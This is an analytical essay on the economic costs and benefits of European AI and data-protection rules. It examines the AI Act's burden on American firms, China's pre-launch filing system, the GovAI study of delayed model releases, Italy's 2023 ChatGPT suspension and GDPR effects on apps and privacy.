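In 2021 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, predicted in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* that the AI Act would impose significant costs on European businesses and consumers. In September 2026 it published Nagrath's *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, which argues that American firms bear a disproportionate share of the costs.

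Her main evidence is that American firms supply most of Europe's AI. American chatbots had more than 95% of European chatbot traffic in 2025, and Chinese ones had 0.03%. Of the 12 developers that have probably trained a model above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, seven are American and one is European. American firms must therefore pay most of the total cost, but the total doesn't show how heavy the burden is on each firm.

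Suppose American firms sell €8 billion of AI in Europe out of €80 billion worldwide, and European firms sell €1 billion there out of €1.1 billion. If complying with a rule costs 2% of European sales, the American firms pay €160 million and the European firms €20 million. The American firms pay eight times as much, but their cost is 0.2% of their worldwide sales, compared with 1.8% for the European firms.

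Both claims can therefore be true if American firms sell most of the AI that Europeans buy and European firms make a larger share of their sales in Europe than American firms do. Nagrath supports the first condition well but gives no figures on the second. But if "disproportionate" means a higher cost relative to a firm's size, American and European firms can't both bear the higher cost. Europe's weaker capital markets and the other causes Bradford names would hold European firms back under any AI rules. GMF's *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"* adds that the AI Act can hardly explain a lag that arose before many of its provisions applied.

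Nagrath's argument about fines is stronger. The AI Act sets its maximum fines as a percentage of worldwide turnover, including revenue that has nothing to do with AI. Microsoft's revenue was $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, and early that year it put its annual AI revenue at $13 billion. Its maximum fine would be $19.7 billion (7%) for banned uses of AI and $8.5 billion (3%) for most other breaches. TheLOWER figure is nearly two-thirds of that AI revenue. A diversified European company would have the same problem, though, and regulators rarely impose the maximum.

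She also argues that Chinese firms, which sell little in Europe, can use the money they save on compliance to catch up with American ones. But they also earn little there. An American developer that makes €1 billion in profit in Europe before €50 million in compliance costs is still €950 million better off than if it sold nothing there. The Act reduces American firms' gains from doing business in Europe, and they can leave if the costs ever exceed those gains. The main exception is a large fine for something a firm has already done, which leaving would not undo.

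ITIF's *Foreign Regulations Undermining Competitiveness Benefiting China* warns that if foreign governments weaken American firms, China will take their place. In Europe, Chinese firms that took over the American firms' customers would also have to comply with the AI Act. The warning is more plausible for markets in Africa or Southeast Asia, if compliance costs in Europe left American firms with much less to invest there.

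### Would American rules hand the lead to China?

American rules could burden American firms more than the AI Act does, because the United States is their home market. In the calculation above, the American firm would then have most of its sales under the rule. ECAEF's *How America risks regulating itself* argues that new AI rules threaten America's technological edge, and blames a precautionary approach for Europe's stagnation. Such rules would help China overtake the United States only if they slowed American developers more than China's own rules and other obstacles slow Chinese ones.

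China's regulation of generative AI starts before launch. A provider must file its service with the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Apps that use an already filed model need only register with a local office. The CAC's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) reports 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps by 31 October 2026. At the end of February the totals were 796 and 481, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*. The number of filed services therefore grew by an average of 56 a month.

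A national standard, translated by the Georgetown research centre CSET, sets a safety baseline for filing and testing these services. Apps must display the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) reports that regulators may take down public services that have not filed, that AI companions with a million registered users need a security assessment, and that app stores must check compliance before listing a service. Some providers must also offer a mode for minors with time limits and parental controls, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*.

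In October 2026 Beijing also proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models. *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) reports that the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad. The controls would not apply to foreigners using Chinese models online. California's SB 53 has no comparable requirement for releasing a model abroad, and it does not require developers to file with the state before launching a chatbot.

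By late 2026 the best Chinese models were some months behind the strongest American ones, but they led among open-weight models. Nagrath notes that the performance gap is narrowing, and developers around the world have turned to Chinese models as a cheaper alternative. Chinese developers made this progress under rules that are in some ways stricter than America's, which is good evidence against the claim that any pre-launch requirement keeps a country far from the frontier.

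The Chinese rules may still have slowed Chinese developers. If those developers are six months behind, they might have been only four months behind without the filing duty. American restrictions on chip exports could also explain part of the gap, and China's large number of engineers may have kept it from being larger. The 1,245 filings are evidence that many services get through the process, but they don't measure how long those services waited or how many developers gave up.

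China's success is also limited evidence about American safety rules because the two countries' rules cover different things. China's filing requirement depends on a service's influence on the public, so a developer can keep training a model while its chatbot waits for clearance. A rule that stopped training would do more harm to a country's competitive position.

The kind of slowdown matters as much as its size. If an American rule delays every release by one month, a six-month lead shrinks to five months and stays there, provided research continues at the same pace. If a rule instead makes American research 5% slower than Chinese research, and the two would otherwise progress equally fast, the lead shrinks by 0.6 months a year and disappears after ten years. The paperwork required by current American frontier laws costs too little to slow research by 5% directly, so anyone who expects America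 to lose its lead because of these laws has to show some larger effect.

### Comparing firms by market exposure

Researchers could test the AI Act's effect by ranking sellers of high-risk software by the EU's share of their sales before the duties start in December 2027. They would then compare changes in profits, research spending and sales outside Europe. Unlike Frey and Presidente, they would need to include European firms.

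Suppose profits fall by 6% at hiring software firms with 90% of their sales in the EU, and by 2% at those with 25% of their sales there. A European recession could cause this difference of 4 percentage points. But if the difference is only 1 point among sellers of marketing software, which the high-risk duties generally don't cover, the duties may explain the other 3 points.

To test whether nationality matters, researchers need to compare European and American firms that make a similar share of their sales in the EU. Suppose that share is 90%. If both groups lose 6%, the rule hurts firms that depend on Europe, whatever their nationality. European firms as a group would still lose more, because more of them depend on Europe. If the European firms lose 8% and the American ones 6%, something else about being European adds to the loss, such as foreign investors withdrawing. Few American firms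 make most of their sales in Europe, so researchers may have to use European exporters that sell mainly outside the EU for the comparison.

Measuring firms' exposure by their EU sales alone would miss some of it. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) distinguishes direct legal duties from contracts that demand compliance, the need to show compliance to win European business, and scrutiny from supervisors. A Kenyan supplier to a German company may have to meet the AI Act's standards without selling anything in the EU under its own name. Researchers who treated that supplier as unexposed would underestimate the effect. Company disclosures could help identify such firms. Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026) reports that only 13% of companies have a formal AI governance framework, but 53% of those frameworks refer to the AI Act. Of the companies that refer to it, 47%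 have their headquarters outside the EU.

This method won't work for frontier models because only 12 developers are above the EU's compute threshold. Researchers would need each developer's European revenue, its spending on EU compliance and what it cut to pay for that compliance. For the comparison with China, they would also need the dates on which Chinese developers applied to file a service, including failed applications, and the dates on which they received clearance.

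## Did European rules delay or block AI models?

A developer that is unsure whether a model complies with European law can release it in the United States first, or keep it out of Europe altogether. Most studies of the GDPR stop before chatbots became popular, so they can't show how often this happens. The most direct evidence comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026 by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation. It covers 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026.

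### How GovAI counted delays

The researchers looked for models that became available in the EU or the UK later than in the United States, or not at all, and then searched public sources for the most likely reason. GovAI's summary of the study gives no minimum length for a delay, so a one-week delay may count the same as a six-month one.

| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld, all four companies | 11% | 7% |
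| Releases delayed or withheld, Meta only | About 26% | About 15% |
| Wait for the highest-ranked model of the time | 71 days for the Claude 3 Opus web app | None |
| Public releases delayed or withheld, January to May 2026 | None | None |

GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases of delay or non-release mainly to regulation, though not necessarily to regulation alone. Nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that wasn't ready. The remaining three are in neither group.

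The 68 cases appear to be the EU total (11% of 375, or about 41) plus the UK total (7%, or about 26), so a model that came late to both places would be counted twice. Regulation was the main cause of between 29 and 41 of the EU cases, depending on how many of the 12 cases not attributed to regulation were in the EU. If GovAI identified the causes correctly, regulation therefore delayed or blocked between about 8% and 11% of releases in the EU.

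Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially the rules on training models with personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video faced more obstacles than text-only models.

### Can companies' explanations be trusted?

Public sources on the cause of a delay often rely on the company's own account, and a company that wants lighter rules has a reason to blame them for a delay that would have happened anyway. But even if companies wrongly blamed regulation in a quarter of the 56 cases, it would still be the main cause of 42 of the 68, or 62%.

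Companies also have reasons not to hold a model back just to make a point about regulation. According to an analysis quoted by Willison (2026), developers recover much of a model's training cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up. A company in talks with a regulator may also prefer to describe a delay caused by a legal problem as a gradual rollout, in which case GovAI would have counted too few regulatory delays.

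Some of the evidence doesn't depend on what companies said. Recordings of faces and voices raise harder privacy questions than text, so data protection law would explain the extra obstacles for image and audio models. But video models also need a lot of computing power, and a company short of chips might launch them in fewer countries at first. A chip shortage is a weaker explanation for the difference between the EU and the UK.

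### The leading models mostly arrived on time

GovAI's percentages weight every release equally. A minor variant that few people wanted counts as much as the best model in the world, so 11% of releases may represent a larger or smaller share of the AI that Europeans could have used.

The wait for leading models is more informative. GovAI ranked models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. UK users never had to wait for the top-ranked model. EU users had one reported wait, for Claude 3 Opus on Anthropic's website, which covered about 6% of the time between ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and May 2026. Developers in the EU could still build products on Claude 3 Opus during that wait, because Anthropic opened its programming interface in the EU and the United States at the same time.

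Meta also raises the average. If it made 75 of the 375 releases, for example, it would account for about 20 of the 41 EU cases, and the rate for the other three companies would be about 7%.

In other respects the study may understate the problem. It covers only models from four companies, and some of the best-known European delays involved products rather than models, or companies outside those four. A January 2025 commentary in Fortune (2025) complained that OpenAI's video tool Sora was still unavailable in the EU and the UK, and listed earlier delays to Google's Gemini, Meta's AI assistant, Microsoft's Copilot and Apple's AI features. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) linked Meta's delays to the GDPR, OpenAI's to the AI Act, and Apple's to the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for the largest platforms. GovAI's dataset doesn't include Apple, so the study can't show how often the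 Digital Markets Act delayed Apple's products.

Delays became rarer over time. GovAI suggests this happened because the companies built up their legal departments and gained more reason to sell everywhere, and because regulators clarified how data protection law applies to language models. By 2026, access to some models was restricted for reasons other than European rules. Developers offered several models, including Claude Mythos and GPT 5.5 Cyber, only to selected organisations, and Anthropic withdrew two models in June because of the American export control order. GovAI concludes that American national security policy may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

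### Has the AI Act caused delays since August 2026?

GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed or blocked any model. But its data cover only ten months of the Act's duties on general-purpose models and end before the Commission could enforce them. The researchers warn that enforcement could still create barriers, according to *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026), a news report on the study.

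The claim that the AI Act caused OpenAI's earlier delay is also doubtful. When Taylor Wessing wrote about the delay in November 2024, none of the Act's duties applied yet. OpenAI may have been preparing for them, but no regulator could have fined it under the Act for launching.

Since August, Europeans have waited for at least three AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users:

| Agent | First launch | Arrival in the UK | Arrival in the EU |
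|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Dots | 29 September 2026 | 2 December for individual subscribers | 2 December for individual subscribers |
| Meta's Muse | 8 September 2026 | 24 November | Not by 3 December |
| Anthropic's Claude Duet | 21 October 2026, as a research preview | Not by 3 December | Not by 3 December |

OpenAI's Dots are agents that run continuously on their own computers in the cloud. According to Le Recul's *OpenAI lance les dots, des agents qui travaillent sans vous* (2026), OpenAI at first excluded Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, but gave companies with Business Premium accounts access everywhere. El Español's *OpenAI lanza sus 'dots' en Europa* (2026) and Tech.eu's *OpenAI rolls out AI assistant dots in UK* (2026) reported that OpenAI launched Dots for individuals there 64 days later. Faisal's *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide*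 (2026) reported that OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide on the same day, so those in Europe had no extra wait.

The AI Act can't fully explain the wait for Dots, because it does not apply in the UK, where Pro subscribers waited just as long. OpenAI may have treated Europe as one region for convenience, or worried about the data protection rules that the EU and the UK share. Businesses had early access, which suggests that the obstacle mainly concerned consumers.

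Muse is more likely to have faced an obstacle specific to the EU. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) describes an assistant that books, buys and negotiates for its user. A month after the launch, it was still limited to the United States and Canada (Ogouchi, 2026, *Muse de Meta passe à la vitesse supérieure*). It reached Britain after 77 days but was still unavailable in the EU in early December. However, Meta has to consider the AI Act, the Digital Markets Act and stricter enforcement of the GDPR in the EU, and the dates alone can't show which of them mattered. Meta may also simply have planned to launch in one English-speaking market at a time.

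All three are products built on models, so a study that counts model releases, like GovAI's, could miss them. Europeans may now get new models on the same day as Americans but wait two or three months for the agents that use them.

### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT in 2023

An order under the GDPR led OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT from Italy for four weeks in 2023. On 20 March, OpenAI discovered a fault that had let some ChatGPT users see other people's chat history and personal information. On 31 March, the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, objecting that it had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train its models. OpenAI cut off Italian users the same day and restored the service on 28 April, after adding age checks and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training.

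Because the order came without warning and affected only Italy, researchers could compare Italians with people in neighbouring countries. Several looked at GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Kreitmeir and Raschky published their first results in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), before the suspension ended, and replaced them with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covers a longer period. Bertomeu and colleagues examined share prices.

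| Study | Comparison | Period | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, first version | Over 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France | First week and a half | New software releases fell by about 50% for two working days, then recovered |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, second version | Over 36,000 programmers in Italy, Austria, France and Spain | Four working days before and four after | No significant change in overall output |
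| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal | Eight weeks before, four during and four after | Coding activity fell by 6.4% |
| Bertomeu and colleagues | Italian firms and similar firms elsewhere in Europe | The four weeks of the suspension | Shares of firms more exposed to generative AI fell about 9% behind |

The 50% fall was from a low base. On a typical day, about 2.4% of the programmers published a finished version of a program, and the suspension cut this by about 1.2 percentage points. The effect appeared only among people who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile, and broader measures of their work showed no significant change.

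With more data, Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant effect on overall output, though programmers resolved about a third fewer reported problems. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days without ChatGPT. The economists suspect that the 2023 version of ChatGPT gave beginners code with errors they couldn't easily spot, but they can't rule out that it distracted them.

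Bonabi and colleagues found nearly the opposite for beginners, who lost the most productivity in their study. They argue that four days is too short to judge software development, which goes through cycles of design, coding and testing. This objection is reasonable, and their figure of a 6.4% loss is the better guide to the whole suspension. Over four weeks, or 20 working days, that equals about one and a quarter days of work. They also found that programmers took up new programming languages 8.4% less often. However, both figures measure activity on public projects, and a programmer can be busier without producing anything more valuable.

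Many Italians also got around the block. Searches for virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, jumped within days. GitHub Copilot, an AI tool for programmers, kept working. Kreitmeir and Raschky also list Google's chatbot Bard as an available alternative, but Bertomeu and colleagues report that Google did not launch it in the EU until 13 July 2023. A complete loss of AI tools would probably have done more damage than the suspension.

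The share price result is the hardest to interpret. The Italian stock market as a whole did not change significantly, so the 9% gap is a difference between groups of Italian firms and does not measure a loss to the economy. The exposed firms' shares also showed no notable recovery in the two months after ChatGPT came back. They should have recovered if investors had been reacting only to the month without it. Investors may have feared further restrictions, or the fall may have had another cause.

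*The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a journal article by the same researchers, focuses on financial analysts. Analysts in Italy published fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same company, and forecasts became less accurate. Because both groups covered the same company, bad news about it can't easily explain the difference. This is firmer evidence that losing ChatGPT disrupted people's work, though in a narrow profession.

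All of these results date from when ChatGPT was a few months old and few businesses had reorganised their work around it. Losing a leading model for a month would probably cost a business more today if its staff depend on AI agents, but the business would also have more rival models to switch to.

### Why Britain had fewer delays under similar law

Italy's order against ChatGPT shows how much a law's effect depends on the regulator enforcing it. The GDPR also applied in France and Spain, but ChatGPT stayed available in both countries because their regulators did not issue such an order.

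The UK adopted the GDPR as a member state, and its data protection law is still broadly the same as the EU's, but AI models have faced more delays in the EU. GovAI attributes the extra delays to more aggressive enforcement and to EU regulators taking longer to clarify how the law applies to training and running language models.

The difference in market size makes this explanation more convincing. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, warns that companies may leave the UK rather than meet requirements they do not already follow elsewhere. The EU has more than six times as many people, so a company has much more reason to do legal work for the EU than for Britain. If market size were decisive, Britain would have had more delays than the EU, but it had fewer.

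A hypothetical example shows how enforcement can produce this result. Suppose a company would earn an extra €50 million by launching a model now rather than in two months, and the largest plausible fine is €1 billion in both Britain and the EU. If the company sees a 2% chance of the fine in Britain, its expected cost there is €20 million, so it launches. If it sees a 10% chance in the EU, its expected cost is €100 million, so it waits. Clear guidance from EU regulators on how to avoid the fine could bring the launch forward without changing the law.

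British regulators told Meta what to change and then let it launch its AI agent, Muse. Before the launch, the data protection regulator told Meta that users must be able to understand and control how the company uses their data, according to *UK Regulators Put Meta's Muse on Notice on Launch Day* (Faisal, 2026). Meta also changed its terms of use in talks with the competition regulator and made a voluntary commitment on monitoring, according to Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026). In *Meta’s AI agent Muse launches in the UK*, Clifton (2026) expected regulators to watch the rollout closely.

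British users gained some protection from these talks. In *Meta’s UK rollout for its Muse AI agent*, Bambridge (2026) compared the two countries' terms and found that Meta is responsible for more of Muse's mistakes in the UK than in the United States. It is not public how much of the 77-day wait went into negotiating this, and the comparison does not settle whether the protection was worth the wait.

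Delays became rarer while the GDPR's text stayed the same, which also suggests that enforcement and guidance influenced them. The proposed Digital Omnibus would change the text to make AI easier to develop. GovAI's results suggest that quicker and more consistent guidance could bring some of the same benefit. The text still matters because it determines which rules regulators can enforce.

The absence of delays in the AI Act's first year is weak evidence about what happens once the Commission imposes fines. Developers faced no fines that year, and a duty that companies can ignore is unlikely to delay a launch. Some developers apparently did not comply. When enforcement began, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reported gaps in the training-data summaries that the Act requires, and researchers had trouble finding many of the summaries that did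 exist.

GovAI's results are less relevant to American frontier safety laws. Most of the European delays came from limits on the use of personal data, and California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act contain no such limits. American developers would also be less willing to withhold a model from the United States, their home market, than from Europe.

### What release records would show

GovAI co-author John Lidiard told Markeviciute, in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, that policymakers should take delays into account when they design AI rules. To do that well, they need to know what caused each delay, and companies' public statements are a poor source. Release logs would show how long each delay lasted. To find the cause, regulators could ask developers for internal documents, written before the launch decision, that show which law worried their lawyers and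 what the company changed while it waited. If the company changed nothing, it was probably waiting for legal clarity or had a commercial reason. If it rewrote its terms or removed data from training, the delay also produced some of the protection the law was meant to provide.

Researchers should also extend GovAI's dataset past August 2026, add products such as agents, and weight each release by how many people use it. The UK is a useful comparison for studying the AI Act's effects because it has similar data protection law but is not bound by the Act. The baseline should be early 2026 rather than the eight-year average, because neither the UK nor the EU had any delays to public releases then.

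If developers delayed 4 of the next 100 models in the EU and none in the UK, the AI Act would be a plausible cause, but so would stricter enforcement of the GDPR. A single cautious company could also account for all four delays. With so few cases, developers' internal documents would be more informative than the percentages.

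## Do fewer startups, apps and launches mean people are worse off?

Researchers can count delayed models, missing startups and missing apps because app stores and investment databases record them within weeks. Nobody keeps a similar record of welfare, the economists' term for how well off people are. Sales figures don't measure it well, because many apps and chatbots are free. Researchers therefore use the counts as a proxy for it.

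Fewer startups, apps or launches mean that a rule has left people worse off only if the rule caused the drop, people would have used the missing products, and they had no equally good alternative. The value they lost must also exceed the harm the rule prevented plus the money and work developers saved by not making the products.

Writers on regulation often skip most of this. Silicon Continent, for example, treats a halving of new apps and the fall in European venture deals as evidence that innovation has slowed. Its author, a former member of the European Parliament, also welcomes the GDPR's protections as a consumer, but gives no figure for their value.

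### Counting apps on Google Play

The figure for new apps comes from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, in which Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) also tried to estimate what the missing apps would have been worth. They followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from July 2016 to October 2019, looking up each one once a quarter. They had no complete catalogue, so they started from an existing list and kept adding the "similar apps" that the store suggested, until the only suggestions not already on the list were new products.

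Until late 2017, about 100,000 apps disappeared each quarter. In the second quarter of 2018, when the GDPR took effect, 600,000 disappeared. Over the surrounding year, the app store lost 1.4 million apps, about 1.1 million more than usual. But few people used these apps, which had a combined market share of about 3%, so losing them probably did users little harm.

The number of new apps matters more, and it fell by 47.2%. The economists' method often found an app only months after its launch. Apps launched near the end of the study had less time to be found, so a simple count would have shown a fall even if the number of launches had not changed. The economists corrected for this by making the counts comparable, for example by including only apps they found in the same quarter as the launch.

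In an October 2019 survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

### Did the GDPR cause the fall?

Soon after the study appeared, researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected in detail that Google was clearing out its store at the time, a point Martin and von Grafenstein also make. In December 2017 Google had announced that it would require apps to meet a minimum technical standard. It was also removing apps that used sensitive data without a privacy policy. The store lost more than 116,000 apps in one day in March 2018, about two months before the GDPR applied, and another half a million by the end of April. Apple had always removed outdated apps from its store, which lost only about a tenth of its apps after the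 GDPR, much as it had before.

Janßen and colleagues considered whether changes to Google's policies explained the exits, but thought they came too early or too late. They point out that 29.7% of apps that asked for sensitive data left within a quarter, compared with 15.6% of those that didn't. The GDPR could explain this difference, but so could a purge of apps without privacy policies.

Their comparison between countries doesn't separate the GDPR's effect from that of removals by Google either. In the year after the GDPR took effect, 42.1% of apps by EU developers disappeared, while the share in six other countries, including India and Japan, ranged from 37.7% to 50%. The economists infer that the law had effects worldwide, but removals by Google would produce the same result. They also found that apps that left the German store left stores outside the EU too, although a developer who found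 the GDPR too expensive could have withdrawn from Europe alone.

The fall in new apps is harder to blame on Google, because new apps roughly halved in Apple's store too. The fall began before May 2018, perhaps because developers were anticipating the law or because the app market was slowing for other reasons. The evidence that the GDPR reduced the number of new apps is therefore better than the evidence that it drove out old ones, but without a control group it doesn't show how much of the 47.2% fall the law caused.

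### Nobody knows which apps will succeed

If developers knew beforehand how popular each app would be, they would respond to higher costs by dropping only the apps that few people would use. Suppose they launch 100 apps a month, of which 10 become popular. A law that cut launches to 53 would then remove 47 unpopular apps and leave all 10 popular ones. If developers could not predict popularity at all, the law would remove the same proportion of popular and unpopular apps, so about five of the 10 popular apps would never appear.

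Janßen and colleagues tested this by comparing the fall in new apps with the fall in successful ones:

| Apps launched after the GDPR | Change |
|---|---|
| All new apps | −47.2% |
| New apps that reached 10,000 installations | −43.7% |
| New apps that reached 100,000 installations | −40.0% |
| Use of new apps, relative to the number of Android users | −45.3% |

The last three figures are nearly as large as the first, whereas they would be close to zero if developers could predict success perfectly. The missing apps would therefore probably have included many popular ones. This is the study's most important finding, and a good reason not to dismiss lost startups or apps as products nobody would have wanted.

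### Turning missing apps into lost surplus

Consumer surplus is the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. If an app is worth €5 to someone who pays €1 for it, the surplus is €4. If the app is free, the surplus is €5, less the value of any privacy the user gives up.

Janßen and colleagues estimated surplus with a model of demand in which each Android user chooses one new app or none each quarter. They inferred how attractive an app is from how many people use it. They had no direct data on use, so they relied on the number of ratings each app received.

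The loss depends on how easily people can replace a missing app with another, which the model measures with a number, σ, between 0 and 1. At 1, apps are perfect substitutes and losing some of them costs users nothing. The economists estimated σ at 0.36 from how each app's share of use changed as the total number of apps rose and fell. If all apps were equally attractive, and few people chose a new one in any quarter, surplus would be roughly proportional to:

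N^(1 − σ)

Here N is the number of apps. With 52.8% of apps left, surplus would fall to 0.528^0.64, or about 66%, of its former level, a drop of about 34%. The full model, which allows apps to differ in quality, gives a similar drop of 32%, from $45.0 billion to $30.6 billion a quarter. If σ were 0.75, the drop would be only about 13%.

The 32% estimate assumes that developers can't predict success at all. In the table, however, successful apps fell by slightly less than all apps, which suggests that developers have some foresight. When the economists allowed for this, a correlation of just 0.12 between expected and actual quality was enough to reproduce the figures for successful apps, and the estimated loss of surplus fell to 17.5%. ITIF (2022) quotes the 32% estimate, but the 17.5% estimate fits the evidence on installations better.

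Both are forecasts of a long-run effect. The loss would reach its full size only once the smaller generations of apps released after the GDPR had replaced all the earlier ones, and the data stop five quarters after the law took effect. If the number of new apps later recovered, the loss would be smaller. That number had not recovered by 2020, when the store gained about 60,000 apps a quarter, compared with roughly 200,000 before the GDPR.

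### What the calculation leaves out

The estimated surplus doesn't include the value of better privacy. It also leaves out people who don't use an app but whose data it collects, such as friends whose phone numbers a user uploads. Suppose a privacy law reduces the surplus from apps by 30 and has no other costs:

| Loss of surplus from apps | Privacy harm avoided | Change in welfare |
|---|---|---|
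| −30 | 10 | −20 |
| −30 | 30 | 0 |
| −30 | 50 | +20 |

The app count and the loss of surplus are the same in every row, so neither is enough to tell whether the law made people better or worse off. A more accurate estimate of the lost surplus of 30 would not help much without knowing whether the avoided harm was closer to 10 or 50.

Janßen and colleagues acknowledge this and make a rough comparison. A loss of $57.48 billion a year, spread over 2 billion Android users, is $28.74 each. On the other side, the average app asked for 1.42 kinds of sensitive access before the GDPR and 1.32 afterwards. The average person uses about 45 apps, and two earlier studies suggest that each kind of access costs a user between $0.25 and $2.50 a year:

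45 × (1.42 − 1.32) × $0.25 = $1.13

45 × (1.42 − 1.32) × $2.50 = $11.25

On these figures, the loss is at least two and a half times the benefit. But the economists have little confidence in their dollar estimates of surplus, because the estimates depend on how strongly users react to prices and most apps are free. If users were 3.5 times as sensitive to price as estimated, the loss would be about $8, below the upper estimate of the benefit. Using the 17.5% fall instead of the 32% fall would also reduce the loss, from $28.74 to about $16.

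The measure of the benefit is incomplete too. It counts what apps ask to access, but not whether developers store the data securely, sell it or delete it on request. The economists also tried to estimate the value of privacy from users' behaviour, but found that apps asking for more sensitive access were, if anything, more popular. This may be because such access makes an app more useful, as a user's location does for a map.

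### Avoided identity theft

CNIL's *GDPR* (2025) notes that very few studies have tried to measure the law's effect on individuals. CNIL has since produced its own estimate for one type of harm. It enforces the GDPR in France, so it has an interest in showing that the law works.

CNIL's *Cybersecurity Economics and the Benefits of GDPR* (2025) examines the duty to tell people when a data breach puts them at high risk. A company that must admit to a breach has more reason to prevent one. The paper estimates that this duty avoided €90–219 million in identity theft losses in France and €585 million to €1.4 billion across the EU. Spread over about 450 million people, the EU figure is roughly €1.30 to €3.20 each, apparently over four years.

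CNIL estimated, rather than observed, a fall in identity theft after the GDPR. It took the cost of identity theft from a survey in six European countries and multiplied it by the reductions of 2.5% and 6.1% that two earlier studies had found for breach notification laws. The higher figure comes from American state laws. If Europeans or their companies reacted differently from Americans, the estimate is wrong.

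About 31% of the estimated EU saving is indirect. Victims of credit card theft shop online less afterwards, which costs businesses an average of €2.06 a week per victim. Researchers had followed victims for only 18 weeks, during which the effect showed no sign of fading. CNIL assumed that it then fades by a fraction d each week, so that the total is:

€2.06 / d

If d is 0.5% a week, the total is €412 per victim, and if it is 1%, €206. CNIL had no evidence for either rate, and at 5% the total would be €41. The total also measures lost revenue, which overstates the loss to society because businesses save the cost of the goods they don't sell and customers keep their money.

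The EU figures are also inconsistent. CNIL puts the direct losses avoided at €405–988 million, but the amounts it assigns to individuals and companies add up to only €269–659 million. The estimate covers only four types of identity theft and one GDPR duty, and leaves out the separate requirement to keep data secure. The true benefit could therefore be much larger than the estimate, or smaller. CNIL attributes 82% of the benefit to companies, so a study of consumers would miss most of it.

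A second CNIL publication, *Cybercrime* (2025), shows how unevenly such losses fall. In a survey of 2,082 people in France, 41% reported fraudulent use of their data. Those who lost money lost €740 on average, but half of them lost less than €200. One person's loss of nearly €20,000 made up about 15% of the total, enough to noticeably raise the average. These losses occurred with the GDPR in force, and they don't show how many the law prevented.

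### Tracking and consent

The best evidence that less tracking protects people from fraud comes from Apple's 2021 decision to make apps ask before tracking iPhone users. *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud* (Bian, Pagel and colleagues, 2023) found that this significantly reduced fraud complaints, especially those involving misuse of personal information. According to the digital rights group EFF, an early version of the study found that a 10% increase in the share of Apple users in a postal area led to about 3% fewer financial fraud complaints.

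Unlike CNIL's estimate, this is an observed effect on people. But the GDPR's effect on fraud may have been smaller, because Apple controls what apps on its phones can do, while many websites only partly complied with the GDPR.

Reinhold Kesler, an economist who co-wrote the app study, has examined four years of data on Apple's policy limiting tracking. According to the trade publication PPC Land, he found almost no shift from free to paid apps, and more data collection rather than less. If developers replace tracking with data they collect themselves, a count of trackers will overstate the gain in privacy.

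Asking for consent also takes up people's time. *Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025) reports a field experiment on cookie banners in which many users dismissed the banners without making a choice. It estimates that people would gain much more from setting their preferences once in the browser than from better banners. A 2026 version estimates that the gain from browser controls would be 150% more than the gain from banning manipulative designs. The benefit of a privacy law can therefore depend heavily on how people exercise their rights. The experiment compares ways of asking for consent, so it doesn't measure the value of the GDPR as a whole.

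### What people say they would pay

Surveys can cover benefits that are hard to observe, such as a feeling of control. In one that Johnson describes, Polish university students valued four of the GDPR's rights at a total of €6.50 a month, or €78 a year. Janßen and colleagues estimated the loss from missing apps at $28.74, so if both figures were right, the GDPR's benefits would exceed that loss.

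But the students answered before the law applied, so they were judging the researchers' description of the rights without having seen how companies would implement them. Johnson also cites annual surveys of Norwegian students from 2018 to 2020, which found no increase in their sense of control over their data. A British estimate cited by CNIL is also lower, valuing more control over personal data at £1.1 billion a year, or about £16 per person.

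Survey answers also depend on whether people are asked what they would pay to avoid targeted advertising or what they would accept for their data. In CNIL's *Are we ready to pay for online services without targeted advertising?* (2025), 25% of French respondents said they would pay to use social networks without targeted advertising, at an average of €6 a month. The average across all respondents was €1.50. In CNIL's *Monetisation of personal data* (2025), based on the same survey, 35% of respondents refused to sell their data at any price. Among those willing to sell, the most common asking price was €10 to €30 a month.

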